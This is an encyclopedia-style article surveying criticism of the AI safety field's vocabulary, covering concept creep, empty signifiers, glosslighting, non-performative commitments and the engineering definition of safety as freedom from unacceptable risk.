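# Criticism of the AI safety field's vocabulary of responsibility, stakeholder alignment and responsible innovation

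## The complaint and the people who make it

AI safety is the research and policy field that tries to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Its practitioners and the companies and governments around them share a set of approving words: safety, alignment, responsibility, stakeholders and responsible innovation. Critics inside and outside the field argue that these words have lost precise meaning, that this vagueness benefits some of the people who use them, and that it hinders the effort to make AI less harmful. The critics come from several disciplines and disagree about which dangers of AI matter most, so their complaint has no founding text or single school of thought behind it.

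### Safety, ethics and responsible AI

People in the field disagree about how much "harm" covers. The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI, whether the harm is a biased decision or a large-scale terrorist attack. They also show that many researchers see the field more narrowly, as dealing mainly with catastrophes that future systems might cause. The field's technical work includes testing for dangerous capabilities, trying to work out what a model computes internally, and alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what some person or group intends, prefers or values.

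AI ethics is the research community that studies bias, injustice, privacy and power in AI. Silva and Oduro (2026) recount in *Whose Safety?* that it grew out of studies of systems already in use, such as face-analysis software whose error rates varied with race and gender and a health-care algorithm that referred too few Black patients. Responsible AI is a label that companies and governments attach to principles and procedures meant to make AI development ethical: bias audits, standard documentation for models, review boards and incident logs. Some writers use the label more loosely; *Measuring the Machine* (2026) includes both the ethics and safety communities in the "Responsible AI community".

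AI safety and AI ethics share far more subject matter than researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025) mapped co-authorship in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within one community. Silva and Oduro used a language model to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract, and found that safety's share rose from 0.5% in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking ethics. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Some of that gap comes from the sorting, because they told the model to define ethics as research on harms to people and groups.

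Laboratories, governments, academics and non-profits all speak for these fields, but they do not all favour the same words. For *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) counted the vocabulary of 424 articles on the website of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Some form of "ethics" appeared in 16 of the articles, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024 alone. *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?* (2025) reports a similar count for technical documents from OpenAI, Google's Gemini and the Chinese company DeepSeek. The documents contained 184 uses of "safety" and related words, 4 of "ethics" and 12 of "responsible", under a broad rule that would also count "responsiveness" as a use of "responsible". Only one of the 184 came from DeepSeek, so the preference for "safety" may be more American than industry-wide.

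Governments sometimes publish work by academics, as when a British government department published the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026). Among the non-profits, the Future of Life Institute campaigns about extinction risk, and BlueDot Impact's *What is AI alignment?* warns the newcomers it trains that the term "AI safety" is ambiguous.

People who disagree this much still talk alike, which needs some explaining. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for six months. It drew more than 30,000 signatures and sharp criticism from researchers who thought it passed over harms the industry was already causing. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) trace much of this quarrel to a factual disagreement about how likely AI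 is to escape human control and to a difference in values. The difference in values is over whether to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, or to attend first to those who already carry the heaviest burdens. They also find a good deal of common ground. Both sides think technology companies usually fail to take responsibility seriously, and both want stronger regulation.

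Shared words let people with different world views work together without settling their differences. Eryk Salvaggio, an artist and researcher who has sat in on AI policy discussions as a sceptic, writes in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (2025) that talk of corporate power sounds political and causes division, whereas everyone can support "safety" and "responsibility", which create "a temporary overlap" between incompatible world views. The machine-learning researcher David Krueger describes a more deliberate choice of words. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he says that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015, in what he views as an effort to gain legitimacy by also covering ordinary problems, such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Both accounts are participants' recollections, but they fit with an ethnography of the AI safety community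 by Ahmed and colleagues. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises the ethnography as showing that shared jargon and close-knit networks help a fairly small group to exert influence.

### Four groups of critics

Researchers worried about loss of control, meaning that people could no longer direct or stop AI systems, think their terms have been diluted. Krueger reports that members of this group popularised the phrase "existential safety" because the meaning of "AI safety" had become too broad. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of AI-caused extinction for more than a decade, complained in the journalist Reed Albergotti's article *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (2024) that one name now covers both keeping AI from killing everyone and keeping bank loans fair.

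Safety engineers consider a system safe when its risk of harm in a given setting stays within an accepted limit, and they find their terms misused. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) accuse AI laboratories of "safety revisionism", or keeping the engineers' words while replacing the methods behind them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) goes further and calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron, arguing that designers can build safety only into a whole system of people and machines, not into a model alone.

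Sociologists and ethics scholars think the wording reflects corporate power. Wilfley and colleagues draw on scholars who argue that companies choose procedural words such as "trust" and "responsibility" over the language of justice because talk of justice is more disruptive inside an institution. Silva and Oduro object to the official scope of "safety", which they think determines whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose as mere bias.

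Philosophers of language study the ambiguity itself. LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, point out that "alignment" suggests moral harmony to the public, while developers measure it by narrow technical proxies and can fall back on that narrower meaning when challenged. They argue that this can be deceptive even if nobody intends it, as long as the misreading is foreseeable and institutions reward it.

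These groups' complaints overlap. Khlaaf and West defend engineering standards, but they object just as strongly to AI companies deciding how much risk the public should bear, which is a complaint about power. Some safety researchers make a charge similar to the sociologists' when they criticize "safetywashing", which means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it adds little or nothing.

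### The argument in four steps

The critics seldom lay their complaint out as a formal argument. Put into steps, it runs like this:

1. The core words lack a shared, testable meaning.
2. This changes what people believe or do.
3. The net effect is harmful.
4. Better wording is available, and adopting it would help.

Each step of the argument needs its own kind of evidence, and the critics have gathered much more for the first steps than for the last.

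People who would define "chair" differently still agree about which objects are chairs, so differing definitions don't prove that a word lacks a shared meaning. A critic has to show informed people applying the word differently to the same cases. Work on robustness, meaning how well a model copes with altered or unfamiliar inputs, is one such case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list it among the technical topics of AI safety, while Silva and Oduro, in sorting their conference papers, put the robustness of narrow or already deployed models in a separate class. Research on discrimination counts as safety on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition but as ethics on Silva and Oduro's. Two pairs of authors are a small sample, so a stronger test would have several teams label the same papers independently and count how often they agree.

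A term can also be testable without being shared. Most people outside the laboratories have never heard of the testable technical stand-ins for alignment that LaCroix and colleagues describe. Other terms are shared but not testable. Khlaaf and West quote developers who want to argue that their models will not cause "large-scale catastrophe". Any reader roughly understands the phrase, but no one could check the claim without a threshold or a definition.

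Evidence about how the vocabulary affects belief and action is harder to get. A good experiment would give two groups the same facts about a system, describe it to one as "aligned" and to the other as "adjusted to match users' ratings", and compare how far each group trusts it. A documented case in which an official approved a system after misreading a term would also be good evidence. The critics mostly offer explanations of how harm could occur. In defence and other hazardous industries, regulators often approve a system on the strength of a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that it is acceptably safe for a particular use. Khlaaf and West fear that an official who meets the same phrase in an AI laboratory's framework will assume the same rigour and approve the system. That is plausible, but they describe a possibility and don't document a case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini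 propose a slower process, in which a narrow idea of safety can exclude useful people because a field's boundaries affect which projects get priority and whom politicians consult as experts. Counts of words on company websites show what companies chose to publish, but not how readers understood it. LaCroix and colleagues cite research in which people who knew less about AI were more receptive to it, but that finding concerns knowledge, and the effect of wording remains a guess.

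A critic who wants to show that vague vocabulary does net harm must weigh its harms against its benefits, and few try. Fearnley and Habli (2025) do this in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. They think the widening of "safety" encourages risk assessors to consider more of the ways AI hurts people and pushes developers to specify which harms they mean. They also think it has fed factional disputes and could stretch the word until it is useless in practice. They decline to call the change progress or regress. Krueger is much more worried about "alignment" than about "safety". He says the debate over safety "isn't too poisoned" by the confusion, even though political opponents have exploited it. His follow-up post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, lists five confusions that the word "alignment" causes, such as calling a model aligned when nobody can prove that it is. He observes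 that all five make the situation look better than it is. If he is right, critics have to judge each word separately.

The claim that better wording would help needs an example of a replacement term that kept its meaning once many people used it, and the record so far is discouraging. According to Krueger, researchers adopted "alignment" as a replacement term for the specific problem of keeping a superintelligent system from turning on people, but after language models became products, the wider profession began using it to mean getting a chatbot to follow instructions. Calls for plainer language date back at least to the 1970s, when the computer scientist Drew McDermott told programmers to stop giving parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND, and to try a name like G0034 and see whether they could still convince anyone that the program understood. LaCroix and colleagues quote and repeat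 this advice half a century later, which suggests that people find it hard to follow.

A reader can agree that the words lack a shared meaning without accepting the rest of the argument. Most ordinary words lack one, as LaCroix and colleagues accept, and people still communicate. Specialists may recover the intended sense from context. Outsiders may already discount what companies write about themselves, in which case the vagueness misleads hardly anyone. Someone else might agree that the words mislead but accept that in exchange for a coalition that can get laws passed. Even a reader who accepts the whole criticism can doubt that new vocabulary would help, because if companies and funders reward vague language, they will reward it in the new vocabulary too.

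### Narrower or broader

Critics who accept the whole argument still disagree about how to fix the vocabulary. Yudkowsky would give extinction risk and unfair lending separate names, since they are separate problems. Anthony Aguirre, who directs the Future of Life Institute, told Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should say "deepfakes". Khlaaf and West would return "safety" to its engineering meaning. LaCroix and colleagues would replace suggestive terms, where possible, with descriptions of the mechanism.

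Harding and Kirk-Giannini, by contrast, want the word "safety" to cover all work that aims to reduce harm from AI, so that researchers on bias and privacy have a voice when governments discuss safety. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, also asks for a broader mandate, partly because talk of extinction has pushed aside engineers' existing work on safe systems.

The two sides disagree about how the meaning of "AI safety" has changed. Albergotti writes that for most of the preceding decade it was mainly the term of a small group concerned with catastrophe, and that others have since broadened it. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replied in the same article that safety work had always included a broad range of harms and that the British government's new institute was trying to narrow its scope. By her account, the meaning that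 Yudkowsky calls broadened is the original one. Reserving "safety" for extinction risk would give Yudkowsky the separate names he asks for, but it would also make official the ranking of harms that Silva and Oduro wrote their paper to oppose.

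## Four ways a word can lose its precise meaning

A word can lose its precise meaning in four ways. The range of things it covers can change, as in the change Yudkowsky and Nelson disagree about. It can hold a coalition together because it stays open to different interpretations. It can have a public meaning and a technical one at the same time, or people can use it to announce an action that nobody then takes. Psychology, political theory and the philosophy of language have theories about these mechanisms, which are easy to confuse and require different kinds of evidence.

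### Concept creep

The psychologist Nick Haslam argued in *Concept Creep* (2016) that psychology's words for the negative side of human experience had gradually widened in two directions. Horizontal creep extends a word to new kinds of cases, and vertical creep extends it to milder ones. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) illustrates both with "bullying". In the 1970s the word referred to intentional, repeated aggression among children against someone with less power. It crept horizontally when people began applying it to adults in workplaces, to shunning and to online abuse, and vertically when they applied it to single acts, to unintended ones and to acts against someone of equal or greater power.

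Haslam expected the broader use of words for harm to have mixed results. Calling negligent parenting "abuse" marks it as something that needs a remedy, but applying such words broadly can also trivialise severe cases and make people over-sensitive to minor ones.

A word can have a broad meaning and still be precise. A school could define bullying to include a single act of exclusion and apply that definition consistently for years. Precision suffers when the old and new senses circulate together and a listener can't tell which one the speaker means. Broadening a word can also make a claim stricter. "There is no bullying at this school" becomes harder to defend as "bullying" broadens, because more events would refute it. Broadening a word of praise has the opposite effect. If "responsible" comes to cover smaller efforts, more people can truthfully call themselves responsible. Haslam's theory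 is about words for harm, so it covers "responsible" only by extension. It fits "safety" better, since safety is the absence of harm and its meaning expands whenever the meaning of "harm" does.

Creep is the easiest of these mechanisms to measure because researchers can compare texts from different years. Haslam and colleagues describe a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, in which "addiction" became less closely associated with substances and more closely with behaviours such as gaming.

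Predictions of creep can also be wrong. Xiao, Baes and colleagues (2023), in *Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*, tested the common complaint that "anxiety" and "depression" now cover everyday worry and sadness. They collected the words that appeared within five words of either word in psychology abstracts and in general American texts, and scored them for emotional severity using ratings from ordinary readers. Average severity rose for both words in both collections between 1970 and 2018, whereas it should have fallen if the complaint were right. This may be because writers increasingly discussed anxiety and depression as clinical conditions, alongside words like "disorder" and "symptom".

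Anyone who alleges creep in the vocabulary of AI therefore needs documents from before and after the supposed change. Loose usage today proves little, since the word may always have been used loosely. Nelson makes a similar point about "safety".

### Empty and floating signifiers

In *On Populist Reason*, the political theorist Ernesto Laclau (2005) tries to explain how people with unrelated grievances come to act as one movement. Suppose workers want higher wages, journalists want a free press and farmers want land. Their demands have nothing in common except that the same regime refuses all of them. If they join forces, one demand or slogan comes to stand for the whole set, and the more demands it stands for, the less it can mean any one of them in particular. Laclau calls such a word an empty signifier, where a signifier is a word or symbol considered apart from what it means. For a short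 time after 1989, he writes, "the market" in Eastern Europe stood for civil freedoms, the end of bureaucratic rule and catching up with the West, as well as an economic arrangement.

Laclau distinguishes emptiness from abstraction. "Furniture" is an abstract word, but it picks out something that tables and chairs share. People who demand "order" during a breakdown may share no idea of what order would look like, and for the moment they don't mind which kind they get. Laclau thinks it is pointless to look for a common definition of such a word. He also denies that vague slogans are a sign of political immaturity, because any movement that unites very different groups will need them. On this account, the vagueness of "safety" allowed it to create the overlap that Salvaggio described.

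Laclau also uses the term floating signifier for a word whose meaning is disputed between rival camps. His example is the defence of the "small man" against the powerful. Supporters of Roosevelt's New Deal used this language in the 1930s, and in the decades after the Second World War American conservatives turned it against liberal elites in government. An empty signifier unites one side of a settled divide, whereas a floating signifier could end up on either side because the divide is still shifting. Laclau adds that the two overlap in practice and that pure cases of either hardly exist.

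The term "empty signifier" is itself imprecise. Ostiguy (2023), in *El significante vacío de Ernesto Laclau*, counts six related meanings in Laclau's work and recommends keeping four. The meaning that matters for AI vocabulary is a word that unites a coalition because its content stays open. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023), in *The Empty Signifier Problem*, use the term in a similar sense when they compare "alignment" to an empty signifier.

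### Strategic polysemy and glosslighting

Polysemy means that one word has several related senses, as "newspaper" can mean a company or the thing it prints. LaCroix and colleagues distinguish innocent polysemy from strategic polysemy. Innocent polysemy is the ordinary flexibility of language, in which listeners work out the sense from context and speakers often have no single exact sense in mind. In strategic polysemy, two or more senses are useful at once, either because different audiences hear different senses or because the speaker can later deny one. Strategic polysemy can be harmless, as in puns.

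Their account of deniability starts from the philosopher Elisabeth Camp's work on insinuation, which separates what speakers officially commit themselves to from what their listeners understand. When George W. Bush cited the Dred Scott case, an infamous Supreme Court ruling on slavery, as a wrong decision, he hinted that he would be willing to see *Roe v. Wade* overturned too, though he had officially said nothing about abortion.

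Retreating to a word's harmless meaning can be even safer in a technical field, where that meaning is already written down. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". Someone uses a technically redefined word for its everyday associations but keeps the narrow definition to fall back on. One of their examples is an influential paper on getting language models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. Its title says that the method "elicits reasoning", but its text leaves open whether the network is "actually" reasoning. Readers who see only the title get the strong claim, and anyone who objects can be shown the caveat.

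LaCroix and colleagues are not quite consistent about intent. Their introduction counts both deliberate and merely foreseeable exploitation of a word's flexibility as strategic polysemy, but their fuller definition describes a speaker who intends to convey more than one sense. They then return to the broader version, which requires no conscious intent to deceive, and the rest of their case depends on it. They support it with Jennifer Saul's work on dogwhistles, coded expressions that carry an extra message for part of the audience. A person can repeat a phrase such as "inner city" without knowing its history and still pass on its racial framing. Similarly, an engineer can say "hallucination" sincerely and still leave the public with the idea that a language model perceives things.

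They then argue for responsibility in three steps. First, using a loaded everyday word when one could coin a neutral term is a choice. Second, the public has misread such words so often that everybody can now predict how it will misread them. Third, continuing to use them is therefore a kind of wilful disregard, and scare quotes or a footnote do not excuse it.

LaCroix and colleagues also distinguish glosslighting from the use of empty signifiers. An empty signifier has no determinate meaning, whereas a strategically polysemous word has several fairly definite meanings that different audiences can take up. "Alignment", for example, can mean moral harmony or a good score on a preference measure, and both senses are clear enough. The distinction works less well for floating signifiers, which they mention alongside empty ones, because a floating signifier also has rival definite meanings. The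 difference there is in who benefits, since opposing camps fight over a floating signifier, while a single speaker can benefit from both senses of a glosslighting term.

### What separates glosslighting from jargon

If the definition doesn't require intent, it could cover a large part of science. Statisticians call a result "significant" when it would rarely arise by chance, but the public takes the word to mean "important". This misreading is foreseeable, it benefits researchers who want press coverage, and they can always defend their usage by citing the textbook definition. Physicists have also redefined "work", "force" and "energy", and hardly anyone thinks they are manipulating the public.

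LaCroix and colleagues don't set out a test for telling the two apart, but their paper suggests three criteria. The first is the audience. They quote the researcher Rainer Rehak, who thinks that odd terms do no harm as long as specialists are talking to one another, and they say that human-like descriptions of AI mostly stayed within expert circles until the 1990s. The second is whether the old meaning stays in use. Science often replaces an everyday concept with a more exact one, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called explication. A physicist who calculates the work done on a crate has set the everyday meaning of "work" aside, whereas a glosslighter needs both meanings at once. The third is who benefits from the confusion. When laypeople misunderstand "work" in physics, it doesn't help anyone attract investors.

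By these standards, "significant" is jargon in a seminar and can be glosslighting in a press release. That seems right, but it means the charge applies to particular uses of a word. LaCroix and colleagues often write about "glosslighting terms" instead, as though one could identify them without looking at how they are used. Their own history of "hallucination" shows the problem with this. They trace it to a 1982 technical report on automatic summarising, where it described complete misreadings of a text, and to image-processing research from 1985, where it described something useful. Those researchers could hardly have foreseen newspaper headlines about hallucinating chatbots. LaCroix and colleagues hold the people who introduce such terms responsible, but the case is stronger against those who later used them in public announcements.

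The definition requires only that speakers be *able* to deny the everyday meaning, and anyone who uses a word with a technical definition can do that. To support the charge, a critic should show that an audience took the everyday meaning and that the speaker retreated when challenged. LaCroix and colleagues argue from selected examples and newspaper headlines, and they do not measure what audiences understood. Since they chose the terms to illustrate the pattern, their examples can't establish how common it is, or how many AI terms mislead nobody. Of the terms they discuss at length, most attribute something like a mind to a machine, and only "alignment" belongs to the vocabulary of responsibility.

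### Non-performative language

The philosopher J. L. Austin noticed that people sometimes do things by speaking. Saying "I promise" in the right circumstances, for example, makes a promise. Austin called such utterances performatives, and he called them "unhappy" when they go wrong, as when a person apologises without meaning it.

In *The Nonperformativity of Antiracism*, Sara Ahmed (2006) applied this idea to British universities after a law passed in 2000 required public bodies to write race-equality policies. She analysed the policies and interviewed staff responsible for diversity at ten universities. Many policies included statements that "we are committed to" equality. Ahmed argues that these statements created the impression that the university had dealt with the problem, which reduced the pressure to deal with it, so they were not simply unhappy performatives. She calls them non-performative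 because announcing the commitment takes the place of carrying it out.

Ahmed had helped to write one of these policies. Her team used it to record racism and inequality at their university. The Equality Challenge Unit, a body that reviewed such policies, praised the document, and the vice-chancellor then congratulated the university on its performance. One of her interviewees described the general pattern as "doing the document rather than doing the doing". In another case, Korean students at Royal Holloway, a college of the University of London, complained of racism on campus and said that the college had not responded properly. A spokeswoman denied it and answered with a statement of good intentions, saying that the college prided itself on its pastoral care.

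Ahmed claims that little action followed the statements, and her interviews support this well. She also makes the bolder claim that the statements helped to prevent action. Staff who watched it happen are good witnesses, but a proper test would compare universities that had made such a statement with similar ones that had not. That would be difficult because the new law required them all to have a policy.

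Some of her interviewees also found the statements useful. When a colleague behaved badly, they could point out that the university had publicly committed itself to something better. Ahmed calls this a "useful lie" because the university does not live by the principles it announces, but staff can hold it to them. A diversity officer can therefore demand action by quoting the same sentence that a vice-chancellor uses to excuse inaction. So Ahmed recommends following a document around an institution to see what people do with it, as well as reading it closely.

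### One sentence, four diagnoses

An AI company might write on its website, "We are committed to responsible innovation in partnership with our stakeholders." Any of the four mechanisms could be at work in that sentence, or none, and a reader can't tell from the wording alone.

A critic would need the company's older documents to find concept creep. Suppose in 2018 the company used "responsible innovation" only for products it had redesigned after consulting the public. By 2026 it also uses the phrase for products it has adjusted slightly after an internal review, and for its donations to schools. Including the slight adjustments is vertical creep, because less effort now qualifies, and including the donations is horizontal creep, because they are a different kind of activity. If the company had used the phrase just as loosely in 2018, there would be no creep.

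"Responsible innovation" would be an empty signifier, in Laclau's sense, if its openness held together supporters who want different things. When a company uses the phrase, a trade union might hear a promise to protect jobs, investors might hear a promise to avoid lawsuits, and a patients' group might expect a say in how the company uses medical data. These different readings show only that the phrase is ambiguous. Stronger evidence would be some of these supporters withdrawing their support once the company specified one meaning. The phrase would be a floating signifier if campaigners quoted it in support of a new licensing law while an industry group quoted it against the same law.

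A claim of glosslighting needs evidence from both the audience and the speaker. A survey might show that most readers take "in partnership with our stakeholders" to mean that people affected by the products share in decisions. If a journalist then asked which of those people had a vote, the company might answer that its governance policy defines stakeholders as investors and business customers. The phrase "responsible innovation" allows a less familiar tactic, the reverse of the one LaCroix and colleagues describe. In research policy it names a demanding framework that asks innovators to include the public and to change course in response, but in everyday speech it means little more than being careful. A company could win credit with specialists for the demanding sense and then retreat to the everyday one.

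Finding non-performative language would require someone inside the company. Suppose an engineer proposes delaying a release so that the people it affects can comment on it. Her manager replies that the company already has a commitment to responsible innovation, and the release goes ahead. That exchange would be much better evidence than a lack of consultation, which might only mean that the company ran out of money or time.

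### The falsifying-event test

All this takes documents, surveys or inside knowledge that most readers don't have. A simpler test, which needs only the sentence itself, is to ask what observable event would make it false. Promises and commitments are kept or broken and aren't true or false in the ordinary way, so the test for them is to ask what event would break them. An outsider must be able to observe the event, and the speaker must not be able to plausibly explain it away.

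It is hard to think of anything the company could do that would clearly break the commitment in its sentence, so outsiders have nothing to hold it to. If the company releases a product without consulting anyone the product affects, it can say that its sales staff talk to customers every week. If it closes its ethics team, it can say that responsibility is now everyone's job.

An invented alternative might read, "Before each major release we will publish the objections of a panel of twelve users, and if seven of them vote against the release we will delay it by thirty days." Releasing ten days after such a vote, or without publishing the objections, would break this commitment. This may be a poor policy, and people can disagree about who should sit on the panel, but the wording is specific enough to make the subject of their disagreement clear.

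The test measures only whether a statement can be checked. "We will hold a breakfast for stakeholders every March" passes easily, even though the commitment hardly matters. A statement made in good faith can also fail. People starting a negotiation may need a phrase they can all accept before they work out the details, and Laclau would expect them to choose one that is open to different interpretations.

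People can also ignore a commitment that is precise enough to check. *How Not to Do Things with Words* (Ahmed, 2016) describes a university whose rules required three people on every panel to have diversity training. A committee decided that all internal panel members should have it. The director of human resources thought this too expensive, and the proposal reached the university's council without the change. After an outside member protested, the council reversed course and required the training for every panel member. Anyone could check this commitment, since a single panel with an untrained member would break it. Yet people in later meetings kept saying that three was enough. When the diversity officer offered to show them the minutes, they looked at her as if she had said something stupid, and she told Ahmed that "sometimes you just give up".

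## Safety: from an engineering standard to an umbrella word

Engineers gave "safety" a precise meaning long before anyone applied the word to AI. Most of the argument over the word today is about which harms it should cover. A separate argument is about whether people who call an AI system safe have done the kind of assessment that engineers expect before using the word.

### What engineers mean by "safe"

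The engineers' vocabulary appears in *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), an International Electrotechnical Commission standard for electronic equipment that protects people from dangerous machinery. The standard defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk". Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and harm means physical injury or damage to health, property or the environment. A risk is tolerable if society, given its current values, accepts it in the context in question.

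A beginner's guide from IEC (2004) applies these ideas to a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which workers lift to clean the blade. Engineers begin by asking what could go wrong and what would prevent it. They might conclude that the motor must cut out once the cover rises 5 millimetres and that the blade must then stop within a second. Next they ask how reliable the cut-out has to be, which depends on whether a failure would bruise a hand or amputate it, and on whether workers lift the cover many times a day or less than once a month. Testing the cut-out by itself can't show whether it is reliable enough, because the same device might be adequate in one factory and not in another.

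In a set of slides on the standard, IEC (2022) imagines a hazard that, without protection, would kill someone about once in 10 years. A protective device that cuts the risk by a factor of 80 reduces this to about once in 800 years. Whether that is safe depends on a threshold. Khlaaf and West report that Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed a limit for nuclear power of about one death a year for every 10,000 people exposed. Suppose a factory applied Starr's limit to a machine with this hazard and protective device. If one worker runs the machine, that worker's yearly risk of death is 1 in 800, more than twelve times the limit, so the machine is unsafe. If twenty workers share the job equally, each faces a yearly risk of 1 in 16,000, and the same machine counts as safe.

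A machine that passes may still need improvement. Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats some risks as intolerable and some as broadly acceptable. The operator must reduce anything in between as far as is reasonably practicable. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn circular on major accident hazards, tells inspectors that the operator must adopt a further precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. The circular values preventing one death at about £1.65 million, so a device that halved the 1-in-800 risk would bring a benefit of about £1,000 a year. It also mentions a suggested multiplier of up to 10 for the most serious risks, which would oblige the operator to spend up to about £10,000 a year. The method involves value judgements at every stage, from the price of a life to the choice of multiplier,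 and requires engineers to write them down.

Now take the claim that a general-purpose language model is safe. People might use the model to write birthday poems, to check drug doses or to summarise intelligence for an army. Each use has its own hazards, exposes different people and calls for its own threshold, so there is no single risk to compare with a single limit. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, makes the comparison with aviation, where regulators certify a particular design under particular requirements and have no procedure for a "generic" vehicle. (Her report dates from March 2023, before any government had an AI safety institute, although it reached a preprint archive only in 2026.)

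Khlaaf's remedy is borrowed from self-driving cars, whose developers state each car's operational design domain, meaning the conditions it can handle, such as highways in clear weather. Khlaaf wants AI developers to name the application, the users and the people whom errors might affect, and then to assess the risks of each intended use separately.

Even then the calculation lacks the likelihood of each hazard, which Khlaaf leaves to future research because the designers of a machine-learning model determine how it learns but not what it learns. Ordinary software has a milder version of this problem. IEC concedes that nobody can generally estimate the probability of failures caused by faulty design. It lets manufacturers claim that they have met a numerical target if they have followed all the procedures in the standard, which are based on industrial experience and judgement. A failure rate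 for software therefore partly reflects confidence in those procedures. AI developers could earn similar confidence only after they had procedures with a comparable record.

### How far the word has widened

Fearnley and Habli take the engineers' definition of safety as their baseline and look for where people discussing AI have gone beyond it. They chose it because AI researchers have borrowed many of safety engineering's methods, industrial standards depend on it, and people in that field largely agree on what it means. Under this definition, harm to health covers death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma.

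Fearnley and Habli find horizontal creep, the spread of a word to new kinds of cases, in two directions. One is towards systemic injustice. A British government paper for the 2023 AI Safety Summit listed bias and disruption to labour markets as safety concerns alongside misuse and loss of control, and Britain's AI Safety Institute counted a system's influence on democracy among its "safety-relevant properties". The other is towards existential risk, the danger that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Fearnley and Habli treat this as a new kind of harm because it includes people losing control over their own future. That classification is reasonable for loss of control but strange for extinction, which is physical harm on the largest possible scale. Extinction differs from an engineer's usual hazards in that nobody can estimate its probability from past accidents.

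Vertical creep, the spread to milder cases, appears mostly in concern about mental and emotional wellbeing. Some researchers have proposed that safety tests for language models cover offensive language, and others want a "mental health" benchmark. Fearnley and Habli think changes in technology explain much of this. Unlike the machines engineers had in mind when they wrote their standards, a chatbot that holds personal conversations can leave its users anxious or dependent on it.

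This shows that people who discuss AI use "safety" more broadly than engineers do. It is weaker evidence that the word's meaning has widened over time, because the baseline comes from a different field. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly tracking the difference between safety in general and AI safety. If Albergotti is right that "AI safety" first meant the prevention of catastrophe, then existential risk was part of the meaning from the start, and injustice and wellbeing were added later. If Nelson is right that the field's scope was always broad, injustice wasn't added later either. Standards writers also expect the definition of "safety" to change when it is combined with another word. According to a note in the *safety* entry of Electropedia, the IEC's online dictionary, the definition may change gradually in "machinery safety" and completely in "workers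 safety".

Fearnley and Habli's list of benefits and costs doesn't depend on which baseline is right. They expect assessors who consider more kinds of harm to notice how the harms interact, including where reducing one makes another worse. They also expect developers' safety cases to explain more clearly why the remaining risk is acceptable and to whom. This second benefit is more a hope than a finding, because although a broad word gives developers a reason to be specific, it also lets them claim safety in general without specifying anything.

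Fearnley and Habli see the inclusion of systemic injustice as a particular point of contention in the field's factional disputes. After the 2023 summit, John Tasioulas, who directed Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, complained that the declaration had stretched safety to cover "Pretty much all values under the sun". Other researchers who work on safe systems are uneasy for a different reason, because they don't want to be associated with effective altruism or longtermism, movements closely linked to research on extinction. Fearnley and Habli also warn that merging safety with other good qualities hides the trade-offs between them and makes it easier to present a general improvement in a model as progress on safety.

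They seem right not to call the change progress or regress, since their evidence concerns usage and they did not measure its consequences. They do think a strictly traditional definition would miss real harms, and they recommend that researchers and policymakers each state which conception they are using.

### Keeping the word and dropping the method

Khlaaf's objection has little to do with how many harms the word covers. She evidently takes a broad view of harm while still insisting on severity, likelihood and a threshold. Her 2023 report treats discrimination as a hazard to assess like any other. Its sample risk assessment includes software that classifies skin cancers and may miss them in patients with darker skin, because its training data represented those patients poorly. She rates this hazard critical in severity and probable in frequency.

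She rejects treating alignment as though it were safety. To an engineer, she argues, an alignment goal is a system requirement, a statement of what people want the system to do. A safety requirement limits the harm the system may cause while doing it. In her example of a self-driving car approaching a turn, the system requirement is that the car should get into the appropriate lane. The safety requirement is that it must not cross a lane boundary if this would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, slow down or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that reached its lane by forcing other drivers to brake hard would meet the system requirement but violate the safety requirement.

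On Khlaaf's account, a team that confuses alignment with safety tests whether the system does what its designers intended and never asks whom the intended behaviour might hurt. She anticipates the objection that passengers don't want to endanger other drivers, so a properly aligned car would also be safe. Her answer is that systems that meet well-intentioned specifications still cause harm that nobody foresaw, so somebody has to look for it separately. That is a strong argument for a separate risk assessment, but it gives much less support to her further claim that alignment shouldn't count as even a part of safety. She accepts that hazards also arise when a system fails to do what its designers intended, and preventing such failures is a large part of what alignment researchers try to do.

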